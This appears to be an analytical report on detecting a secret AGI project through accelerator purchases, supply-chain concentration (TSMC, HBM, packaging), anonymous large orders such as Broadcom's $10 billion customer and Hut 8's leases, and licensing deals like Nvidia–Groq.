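# Detecting a secret AGI project from chip purchases and supply-chain consolidation

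## What a secret AGI project would have to buy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does at least as well as people at every kind of mental work. Several companies are openly trying to build it. They train their models on AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI. They install hundreds of thousands of these chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Very few firms can make the chips, the memory inside them, or the machines that print them.

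A secret AGI project is one whose existence, scale or purpose its backers hide from outside governments and the public. It would need roughly the same chips as other AI developers, from roughly the same factories. The question is whether acquiring that hardware would reveal the project.

Hardware evidence has never publicly exposed a secret AGI project, so investigators have to rely on related cases, such as chip smuggling and large orders from unnamed buyers, and on reasoning about what a project would need and who would notice. The chance of detection depends a lot on who is keeping the secret.

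### Four kinds of secret project

A classified state program has powers over its suppliers that no private buyer has. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts, and lets the president control how scarce supplies reach the market. In the extreme case, the government could take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is contested. A government can also classify the contract, but it can't create extra chips. If it takes a large part of a year's output, other customers wait longer for theirs, and those delays are evidence of the purchase.

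A front company buys openly on somebody else's behalf, so the order, invoice and customs entry all exist but name the front company instead of the real buyer. An investigator needs to search these records for purchases that don't fit the company, such as several thousand servers delivered to a firm with few staff and no obvious product.

An unknown private developer has no state to protect it, and has to raise money, hire engineers, find a building and get a grid connection. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, lists public sources where those steps show up: import databases, building permits, grid connection requests, job adverts, satellite images and water-use data. It proposes linking them all into one network, which would connect a new building to a power request and a burst of hiring. That seems a sensible way to detect a start-up that is careless or in a hurry. A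 patient one could spread the same steps over several companies, which would make it resemble a front-company case.

A known AI company could run a secret AGI project without making any suspicious purchases because it already owns the chips, so purchase records are almost useless for detecting it.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

An accelerator goes through six stages before it does any work, and somebody keeps a record at each.

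The first step is chip design, where Nvidia leads, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large data-center operators such as Google design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). One firm supplies about 86% of all AI accelerators, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The big designers publish their earnings, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses their revenue and estimated prices to estimate how many chips they sold, but this doesn't show who bought them.

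The designer then sends its plans to a factory, or fab, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in accelerators. TSMC prints them with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC's order book is therefore the closest thing the industry has to a central register, but an unusual customer would be hard to spot there by volume. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025. Phones, laptops and other products also use these wafers, and a secret order could be disguised as an order for one of those products.

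Purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are much harder to disguise. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, because training a large model requires moving enormous amounts of data between the two. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the whole market. The four big designers bought over 90% of the supply by value in 2025, so a fifth large customer would be conspicuous. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

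The next stage is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working accelerator. TSMC does about 90% of it, with a process called CoWoS, and the same four designers used over 90% of the capacity. A buyer who got the wafers and memory without attracting attention would still need TSMC to package them.

Akimitsu compares these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. ASML's machines score 10,000, packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud computing only 1,410. Akimitsu is studying economic vulnerability, but the scores are also useful for finding a hidden buyer, because the stages closer to the factories have fewer sellers to question.

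Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell then build the packaged chips into servers and racks. This is the first stage at which a chip has a delivery address, along with an invoice, shipping papers and, if it crosses a border, a customs entry. Commercial services such as ImportGenius and Panjiva supply trade data of this kind. It is also easy to lose track of a chip at this stage, because the server maker's customer may not be the final user.

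The last purchase is the data center. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, but anyone with land and power can build a data center. The records here are physical and local. For *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI finds and measures sites using permits, company disclosures and satellite images. When it has no better evidence, it infers a site's power from the visible cooling equipment.

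Outsiders may not be able to read the records a purchase leaves. TSMC and SK Hynix know who their customers are, and a friendly government could ask them. An independent researcher has only earnings reports, trade data and overhead images of buildings. Taipei or Washington might therefore easily spot a purchase that no one else can see. If Washington is the buyer, the government best placed to question the suppliers is also the one keeping the project secret.

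Scher and colleagues want to monitor HBM production, logic fabrication and every later step, along with ASML's machines. They caution that China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. This caveat has become more important since they wrote. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site filled only with Chinese-made chips and has switched part of it on. A project supplied this way would not appear in Nvidia's sales.

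It would have less capacity as a result. China remains constrained in several of the advanced stages, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest site.

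Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a fab that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex for a project to build secretly, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Their argument weakens if AI systems come to need less computing, since a simpler chip from a smaller fab might then be enough.

### How much hardware

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of simply counting them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100e as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, so a chip with twice that performance counts as two. The unit measures the hardware's maximum performance, which real workloads never quite reach.

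The best-known estimate of how large a government project could get comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). At its peak, the Apollo program took about 0.8% of US GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share, or about $122 billion. Berg and Ho calculated that three years of Apollo-level spending would pay for a training run roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

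They then checked the answer another way. They projected Nvidia's sales to American customers to the end of 2027, which came to about $230 billion a year, and imagined one national project taking over all of the hardware. This gave their figure of 27 million H100e, which they estimated would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City uses on average.

The largest known sites look like this beside it, on Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026:

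| Site | Capacity (H100e) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| *National project, as Berg and Ho estimated it* | *27,000,000* | *7,400 MW* |

The imagined project is eighteen times the size of Colossus 2. It is bigger than everything the industry had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's note *Largest AI Data Center* puts at 20.2 million H100e. Berg and Ho left open how secret their project would be, but the hardware couldn't be secret at that size, because the project would use most of the accelerators in the United States and their previous users would notice losing them.

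Berg and Ho's power figure of 7.4 GW looks too low. They assumed that chips would run at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves) and that hardware would become 40% more energy-efficient every year. Colossus 2 has about 0.84 kilowatts of capacity for each H100e. At that ratio, 27 million H100e would need nearly 23 GW, well above the 15.7 GW total for all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Newer chips would reduce this somewhat, but a project of this size would probably still need more than 7.4 GW.

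The spending, however, would no longer stand out. A buyer who wanted a million H100e would have been highly unusual in 2024, but in late 2026 other companies are buying on that scale. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, so American business was spending a larger share of the economy on AI than the government spent on Apollo. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, Elon Musk is "highly confident" that SpaceX alone can build 10 GW in 2027.

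A secret project could also be far smaller. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100e, running for 100 days, could perform about 3×10²⁹ operations. The largest training run they knew of in mid-2025, for Grok 3, took about 4×10²⁶, which by the same conversion would need only about 36,000 H100e for 100 days. Keeping up with the leading developers would take more. Epoch AI has projected that the largest single run could use around 2.5 million H100e by about 2027 if trends hold. Nobody knows how much computing AGI requires, and the chance of detecting a secret project depends heavily on that amount. A buyer could not hide a purchase of 27 million H100e, but 36,000 is less than 0.2% of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

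### What a suspicious purchase is worth

Two quantities determine how far an odd order should change anyone's mind about whether a secret project exists. The base rate is how probable a secret project was before anyone saw the order. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the order is if a secret project exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose a supermarket cashier tries to guess whether a customer who buys ten bags of ice is giving a party. Of the day's 1,000 customers, 10 are giving one, so the base rate is 1%. Half of those 10 buy that much ice, as does 1 in 100 of the other customers. A party-giver is therefore 50 times as likely as anyone else to buy it, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. Yet only about a third of the customers who buy that much ice are giving a party, because they include five party-givers and about ten others.

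The size of a chip order does little to separate a secret project from a normal customer, because cloud companies buy accelerators in vast quantities for ordinary reasons. A government priority order under the Defense Production Act isn't a clear sign of a secret project either. According to Berg and Ho, officials invoked the Act over 100 times during the Covid pandemic.

The base rate is even harder to estimate, because there are no known secret AGI projects to count. We have only a public argument that governments will want one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation of its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. It also recommended that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX Rating" so that the project would get national priority.

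In *The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar cluster to be built at record speed.

Neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner described a secret purchase. The Commission made its proposal in a public report. Aschenbrenner expected the research to be secret, but he also expected Congress to vote trillions for chips and power. These documents are therefore some reason to expect a state project, but a much weaker reason to expect one that buys its hardware in secret.

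US government involvement has been much more modest so far. On October 4, 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, and it will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its name can mislead, because an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. A federal contract for "Super Intelligence" hardware may therefore be for ordinary office AI.

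## Large chip orders from unnamed buyers

Outsiders usually learn about a large chip order from the seller. Companies that sell chips, servers or data-center space want investors to know how much business they have won, and stock-market rules require them to disclose some of it. Their customers often insist on staying anonymous, so the seller announces the price of the order without naming the buyer, and journalists and analysts try to work out who it is. A secret AGI project could come to public notice this way, but many ordinary customers do too.

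### How an order becomes public

Investors in a listed chip company usually learn the value of a large order from its quarterly earnings call, along with roughly when the company will deliver it and often the type of chip. In December 2025, for example, Broadcom's executives reported $73 billion of AI orders on hand, including more than $10 billion of network switches, and expected to deliver them over the next 18 months. Investors rarely learn where the chips will go or what the buyer wants them for. Executives also choose which orders to mention, so a sale they would rather not discuss may appear only as part of total revenue.

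American accounting rules require a company to disclose in its accounts each customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name it. For the three months to April 2026, Nvidia reported three such customers, at 21%, 17% and 16% of its $81.6 billion in revenue, so the largest spent about $17 billion. These three may not be AI developers, because the figures cover direct customers, meaning whoever buys from Nvidia itself, and many of those are distributors or manufacturers that build servers for somebody else. Libnanews' *Nvidia* points out that several companies may use equipment that a single intermediary bought.

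Nvidia's figures by country are easy to misread because they classify revenue by where the customer is headquartered. In Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, customers based in Taiwan account for $42.3 billion of revenue. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center portion was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It does not publish a destination for the other 24%, which could be worth as much as $10 billion.

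A developer that rents its chips may not appear as a buyer. Nvidia disclosed that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by purchasing cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is probably the company. The start-up Safe Superintelligence uses Google's TPUs through Google's cloud, according to Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan.

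Customs and shipping records can include a description of the goods, their value or weight, the date, the port and the importer. In the United States, however, the shipping records sold by commercial services cover cargo that arrives by sea, and expensive servers often travel by air. Importers can also ask the government to keep their names out of the public data. Even a complete record may identify only a freight agent or a front company.

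Export licences create some extra records. Since February 2026, the US government has granted licences for Nvidia to ship small numbers of its H200 chips to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first pass through the United States for inspection. Each batch therefore counts as a US import and is subject to a 25% tariff. By May, Nvidia had earned nothing under these licences. Such records could help the US government track a licensed buyer, but a secret project would have little reason to apply for a licence.

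Data-center leases give outsiders much better information about the site. Landlords typically announce the location, power supply, rent and opening date. But the rent covers the building, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the tenant will install. The landlord may also keep the tenant's name confidential.

Leaks are often the quickest way to identify an unnamed buyer. People inside a deal can tell a reporter who the buyer is months before any company discloses it. But they may know only part of the story, and readers can't check what they say.

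### The $10 billion Broadcom order

By early September 2025, three companies were already buying Broadcom's custom AI accelerators, which it calls XPUs. That month, Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, told investors that one of the other prospects it had been working with on their own accelerators had placed production orders worth over $10 billion for "AI racks based on our XPUs". He did not name the customer.

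Analysts soon agreed that Broadcom's unnamed $10 billion customer was probably OpenAI. CNBC's *Broadcom stock jumps 15% on new $10 billion customer* (2025) reported their guess and the rise in Broadcom's shares after the news.

It was reasonable to guess that the buyer was OpenAI. OpenAI was developing a chip with Broadcom, and Tan's description of a prospect with its own accelerator seemed to fit OpenAI better than a company buying somebody else's design. The dates also fitted. Earlier reports had put OpenAI's first deployment between late 2026 and early 2027. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor*, Anton Shilov reasoned that if Broadcom delivered the hardware in June or July 2026, the customer could deploy it that autumn.

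The customer's name also leaked. Several sources confirmed that it was OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to mass-produce custom AI chips with Broadcom*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

Shilov also estimated that $10 billion would buy one to two million accelerators at $5,000 to $10,000 each. This assumes the whole price went to accelerators, but the order was for racks, which also contain networking and other equipment. The $10 billion would buy far fewer chips if each cost more or if the other equipment took a large share. Shilov did warn that nobody had officially confirmed OpenAI as the buyer.

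On October 13, OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom announced a deal to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design. Broadcom would start installing the racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Newsio's *Broadcom's chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025) reported that Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's chip division, appeared on television with OpenAI's president the same day and said that OpenAI was not the $10 billion customer. His statement contradicted the September rumours, which the deal had seemed to confirm.

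Even this denial was a little evasive. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs*, whose author had assumed "like everyone else" that the buyer was OpenAI, points out that Kawwas actually said Broadcom had not yet received a $10 billion purchase order from OpenAI. Most people took that as a no, although it didn't strictly answer whether OpenAI was the buyer.

Tan said on the December earnings call that Broadcom had received the $10 billion order from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for racks of Ironwood, Google's latest TPU. He added that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware for delivery in late 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* quotes the same statement.

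So the buyer was a different AI company, and the chip was one that Google already used. Broadcom makes TPUs for Google and counts them among its XPUs, so Tan's phrase about racks was accurate. His remark about customers working on their own accelerators was misleading because it encouraged listeners to assume that a new customer meant a new chip.

The case for OpenAI was also weaker than it seemed, because the expected deployment date, the match with Tan's wording and perhaps the leaks all came from the fact that OpenAI and Broadcom had a chip project. Somebody who knew about that project could have told a reporter in good faith that OpenAI was Broadcom's new customer. These three clues should raise confidence less than three independent ones would.

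If a secret project had placed the order, the mistake would have helped to hide it, because for several weeks most people who followed the industry thought they knew who the buyer was and had little reason to keep looking. A secret buyer would also have tried hard to stop Broadcom from correcting the mistake.

In December Tan said that another new customer, Broadcom's fifth for custom accelerators, had placed a $1 billion order for late 2026. The Next Platform had already counted OpenAI as the fifth customer in October. When analysts asked Tan whether they had identified the buyer correctly this time, he declined to answer.

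### An anonymous tenant and an anonymous AMD buyer

Hut 8, which began as a bitcoin miner, now builds data centers for AI companies. In May 2026 it leased out the first half of Beacon Point, a campus in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8 (2026) announced that the 15-year lease covers 352 megawatts of computing equipment and is worth $9.8 billion. It also named the power company and gave an expected opening date, but described the tenant only as a confidential company with a high credit rating. In July, Hut 8 announced that the same tenant had leased another 352 megawatts. Together, the two leases are worth $19.6 billion, or up to $50.2 billion if the tenant exercises every renewal option.

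Eight days later the Financial Times reported that the tenant was Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied it at the time (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*).

The Broadcom affair is a good reason not to treat anonymous sources as proof, but some public evidence is also consistent with Nvidia being the tenant. Hut 8 was building the campus to DSX, Nvidia's design for large AI sites, though this is a weak clue because Nvidia also promotes DSX to other companies. A more useful clue is in Nvidia's accounts to April 26, ten days before Hut 8 announced the first lease. Nvidia reported $32.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin, mainly for data centers to support its research and development. The accounts don't identify Beacon Point, but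 they show that Nvidia had already committed to renting data centers on this scale.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8's $50bn Texas data centre* argues that the lease probably required confidentiality, because Hut 8 had good reason to name such a creditworthy tenant. Large technology companies routinely ask for this, so the secrecy has an ordinary explanation.

Confirming that Nvidia is the tenant would still not establish who will use the chips. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia might sublet the site to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that buy its GPUs and rent out computing. The landlord, Hut 8, would then rent to Nvidia, Nvidia to a neocloud, and the neocloud to its customer, putting three contracts between Hut 8 and the final user.

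On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 announced another anonymous lease, to "a developer of frontier AI models". The tenant will pay $7.2 billion over 18 years for a site with about 200 megawatts of power, which Hut 8 hopes to finish by the middle of 2027. If the site used as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, it could hold about 240,000 H100e. That is more than six times as many as a 100-day training run the size of Grok 3's would need.

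On the same day, Hut 8 agreed to pay up to $460 million for interests in four sites belonging to American Bitcoin, a company it controls. Mark Palmer, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, believes the new lease is for one of these sites, called Vega, according to The Block's *StoneX raises Hut 8 price target to $183* (2026). A landlord's other deals may therefore reveal a project even when its name is hidden.

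An unnamed frontier developer with a new 200-megawatt site is much more likely to be a known AI company hiding its plans from competitors than a secret AGI project, even though it closely matches what someone searching for such a project would look for. A project trying to hide its purpose would be unlikely to let its landlord disclose that purpose to investors.

The AMD order was smaller, and less is publicly known about it. In March 2026, Akash Systems (2026), a start-up that uses synthetic diamond to cool chips, announced a $300 million launch order for servers containing AMD's MI350X accelerators. In *Diamond-cooled AMD Instinct MI350X servers get major $300 million customer*, Thubron describes the buyer as an undisclosed US customer, probably a technology firm or data-center operator.

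The exact chip model in this order is public, which is more than Broadcom disclosed at first. The cooling system is another clue about the buyer, but it doesn't suggest secrecy, because Akash advertises up to 22% more computing per watt, which would appeal to any operator short of power. Only the missing name points to a secret project, and the Broadcom and Hut 8 cases show that a missing name is weak evidence.

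### What would make an order anomalous

A well-run secret project might avoid being listed as an "unnamed customer", because that could prompt journalists to investigate. It could instead buy chips through a front company with a dull name and a plausible business, so named buyers deserve the same scrutiny as anonymous ones.

An order may be far too large for the buyer's revenue or products. If a firm with sales of $50 million buys $2 billion of servers, somebody else must be supplying the money. That could be a government, but in the AI industry it is usually investors or a bank. The Next Platform estimated that OpenAI's deal with Broadcom would bring Broadcom $160–200 billion over four years, many times what OpenAI was earning when it signed. A test based on revenue would therefore flag some of the best-known AI developers. It should work better on companies outside the industry, such as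 High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that bought thousands of GPUs before it founded the AI developer DeepSeek.

A buyer may also have no known data center that could hold the chips. Perhaps it is hiding one or plans to send the chips elsewhere, but very often the building isn't ready. Hut 8 leased the first part of Beacon Point in May 2026 and expects to deliver the first hall in the third quarter of 2027. Nvidia warns investors that shortages of buildings, energy and capital could delay its customers' projects. The buyer may also be renting space that is registered in a landlord's name. It is more suspicious if there is still no sign of a site a year or two after the chips arrive.

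Buyers with no history attract attention because front companies are often new. US officials have investigated the Nvidia purchases of one young company, Megaspeed of Singapore. But the AI boom has created many new companies with large orders, which makes a short history less useful as a warning sign. Some are neoclouds. Others exist only to own one site or borrow money for it. Hut 8, for example, will use such a subsidiary as the landlord for its December lease.

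Networking equipment might be a better guide to the buyer's purpose. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, so the buyer needs very fast connections between racks as well as inside them. A company that only runs finished models can often divide the work among smaller groups of chips that exchange much less data with one another. A large order for chips and enough high-speed switches to connect them all therefore suggests one big training cluster.

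Cloud companies also build clusters like this, because their customers want to rent them, and suppliers increasingly sell the chips and the network as a package. OpenAI's racks from Broadcom will have fast Ethernet links both inside and between them, even though The Next Platform expects OpenAI to use the chips to run models. The share of a customer's spending that goes to networking may help a little. According to Nvidia, networking made up between 11% and 18% of its data-center revenue in each of the last three financial years, so a customer that spends 40% on it is unusual, though it may only be replacing an old network.

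An order that fails several of these tests looks much more suspicious than an order that fails one, but the tests overlap. A typical new neocloud has little revenue, no history and an unfinished building, all because it is new. Counting these as three separate warnings repeats the mistake people made with OpenAI and Broadcom. A stronger combination would be an established company in an unrelated business that takes delivery of a complete training cluster and has no cloud customers, because few innocent firms seem likely to fit that description.

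### How large an order must be to stand out

Nvidia's sales have grown so fast that orders that made headlines in 2025 are now small by comparison. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, or about $1.2 billion a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table shows how long Nvidia's data-center sales would take, at that rate, to equal the value of each order.

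| Order | Value | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| AMD servers from Akash, March 2026 | $0.3 billion | 6 hours |
| Broadcom's fifth customer, late 2025 | $1 billion | 20 hours |
| Anthropic's first TPU order, 2025 | $10 billion | 8.5 days |
| Both of Anthropic's TPU orders | $21 billion | 18 days |

A training run the size of Grok 3's would belong near the top of this table. The Next Platform estimated in October 2025 that $300–325 billion would buy Nvidia systems with about 12 million Blackwell processor dies, or roughly $25,000–27,000 per die, including its share of the rack. Each die is slightly faster than an H100, so the 36,000 H100e needed to match Grok 3's training compute in 100 days would cost less than $1 billion, and Nvidia sells that much in under a day.

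The 10% disclosure rule also misses larger purchases as Nvidia's revenue grows. A direct customer had to spend about $4.4 billion in a quarter to reach the threshold in the spring of 2025, and now has to spend $11.6 billion. Based on The Next Platform's prices, a buyer could spend just under that in a quarter and acquire enough hardware for a site of about 360 to 390 megawatts, more than half the size of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

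The growth in sales also makes a new buyer hard to spot. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue between the biggest cloud and internet companies and everyone else, a group that includes neoclouds, industrial firms and governments. Sales to this second group rose from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion in a year, according to Libnanews. They increased by about $7 billion in the latest quarter. A secret project that started buying $3 billion of equipment a quarter would account for less than half of that increase.

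An order is more conspicuous when the seller is small. Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a single $10 billion order was worth announcing. For Akash, a $300 million order was enough for a press release. A buyer would probably attract less attention by buying ordinary Nvidia servers through an established manufacturer than by ordering custom chips or a new cooling system whose maker wants publicity.

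Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at the equivalent of $122 billion a year, or about $30 billion a quarter. If a secret AGI project spent that much with Nvidia, it would account for 26% of the company's current revenue, whereas the largest direct customer in the October quarter accounted for 14%. But if the project bought through three server makers, Nvidia could attribute the sales to them, and outsiders would see from its accounts only that three anonymous customers had bought more than before.

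## Exclusive licences, reserved capacity and takeovers of chip suppliers

Every chip order gives outsiders another chance to notice the buyer. A project that expects to need hardware for years might therefore try to control its supply by licensing a chip design, reserving a factory's future output or buying a supplier. Vertical consolidation is one organisation gaining control of several stages of chip supply. Many AI companies have been consolidating in this way since 2025, mostly in public.

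### Six ways to control supply

An exclusive licence gives its holder the right to use a chip design and stops the owner from licensing it to anyone else. A secret project could get a working chip years sooner this way than by designing one, and keep it from competitors. Companies must notify the US antitrust agencies before most large acquisitions, and an exclusive licence can count as an acquisition. But the agencies keep these notifications confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the agencies sue to block the deal or a listed company discloses it.

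A non-exclusive licence gives the holder little control over a chip design, because the owner can still license it to others. The holder gains much more control by also hiring the people who made the design, because nobody else can then easily improve it. Such deals might appeal to a secret project because companies have often made them without notifying the antitrust agencies. But the sudden departure of a start-up's founder and most of its engineers is hard to hide.

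A company can also reserve memory, packaging or wafer capacity long before it needs any. This matters most in a shortage, when a secret project that waited until its data center was ready might find nothing left to buy. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has effectively allocated its production through 2029, partly in firm contracts and partly in volumes that customers are still negotiating. Listed companies disclose the total value of their large purchase commitments but don't usually break it down by supplier.

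Shares in a supplier can give an investor information about its plans, a seat on its board or influence over who gets its chips first. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a company listed in the United States has to report the stake publicly, but a stake in a private company can stay secret. Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on securities of private companies in the year to January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

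A takeover gives the buyer the supplier's designs, engineers, finished chips and order book. It also leaves the most records. The buyer normally has to notify the antitrust agencies, and a foreign buyer of an American chip company may also need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks. A US government project could avoid the antitrust notification, because the law exempts transfers to federal agencies.

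Designing chips in-house takes years, but the project then doesn't depend on anyone else's design. It also makes the hardware harder to assess, because outsiders would have to guess the speed of an unpublished chip, whereas they can look up the speed of an Nvidia GPU. Even an accurate count of the chips would therefore be hard to convert into H100e. The design work would show up in job adverts and perhaps patents, and the project would still have to order wafers, memory and packaging from the usual suppliers.

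### Nvidia and Groq

On December 24, 2025, Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running finished AI models (inference), announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia. It described the licence as non-exclusive and said it would remain independent, but its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, would join Nvidia. Most of its software engineers and hardware designers went too, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026).

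Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. Nvidia's annual accounts put it at $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The other $3 billion may be pay for the staff who moved, which accountants would usually record separately. In its accounts to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed just under $1 billion still to pay.

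In its annual accounts, Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85%, to goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the separate assets it can identify. Under American accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business. Nvidia therefore accounted for the deal as if it had bought a business, although it says publicly that it "did not acquire Groq". Groq did not file the deal for antitrust review, so an investigator would have found evidence of it in Nvidia's accounts but not in merger notifications.

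US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) complained to Nvidia in March that Groq's technology would be worth much less to other licensees now that its key engineers worked for Nvidia. They also cited a federal rule that lets antitrust agencies disregard any arrangement a company uses to avoid notifying them of a deal, and judge the deal by its substance. The Justice Department had opened an inquiry soon after the Groq deal was announced. According to The Indian Express's *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, officials might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal. They had reached no conclusion by September 2026.

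The Groq deal can be read as preparation for a secret AGI project. Such a project would have to run many copies of any model it trained, and fast inference chips would help with that. Whoever ran it might also want to keep those chips from other developers, and OpenAI's talks with Groq reportedly ended after the deal.

But Nvidia had ordinary reasons to want the same things. Groq was a competitor in inference, where Nvidia is less dominant than in training, and a licence let Nvidia avoid a long merger review. Groq still sells cloud services, and Nvidia has put the licensed technology on sale. Nvidia announced Groq 3 LPX, an inference processor using Groq's design, in March 2026 and reported with its summer results that it was in full production. A secret project would have had little reason to offer its new chip to competitors.

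Nvidia has used this kind of deal more than once. In September 2025 it licensed technology from Enfabrica, a start-up whose systems connect large numbers of AI chips. It also paid $6 billion to license a "model factory" from the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

The Poolside deal is more relevant to a secret project than the Groq deal is, because a company that only wanted to sell chips would have less need for a system that builds models. But Nvidia openly develops its own models, including the Nemotron series, and has committed $29 billion to renting cloud computing for these models and its self-driving software, so Poolside's technology also has an obvious use in Nvidia's public work.

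### OpenAI's memory agreements and its own chip

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to expand production of advanced memory for OpenAI's Stargate data-center program, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. DRAM is the working memory in nearly every computer, and manufacturers stack DRAM chips to make HBM. Tom's Hardware estimated that 900,000 wafers a month might be around 40% of the world's output.

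OpenAI had not bought the wafers, though it appeared to have cornered the memory market. Jie points out that the agreements were preliminary and that the 900,000 wafers a month was a production target, not a binding order. According to Contrary Research, a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted this amount in 2029. Contrary Research put the combined capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix at about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026. The target was about 69% of that capacity, so there is good reason to doubt that OpenAI could have received that many wafers soon.

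Under the plan, the suppliers were to deliver uncut wafers instead of finished memory, which would have suited a secret buyer. A DRAM wafer can become ordinary memory for servers or HBM for accelerators, so an observer could learn little from wafer deliveries about how many accelerators the buyer was building. Someone would still have to cut, test and stack the chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix are the companies most likely to do it.

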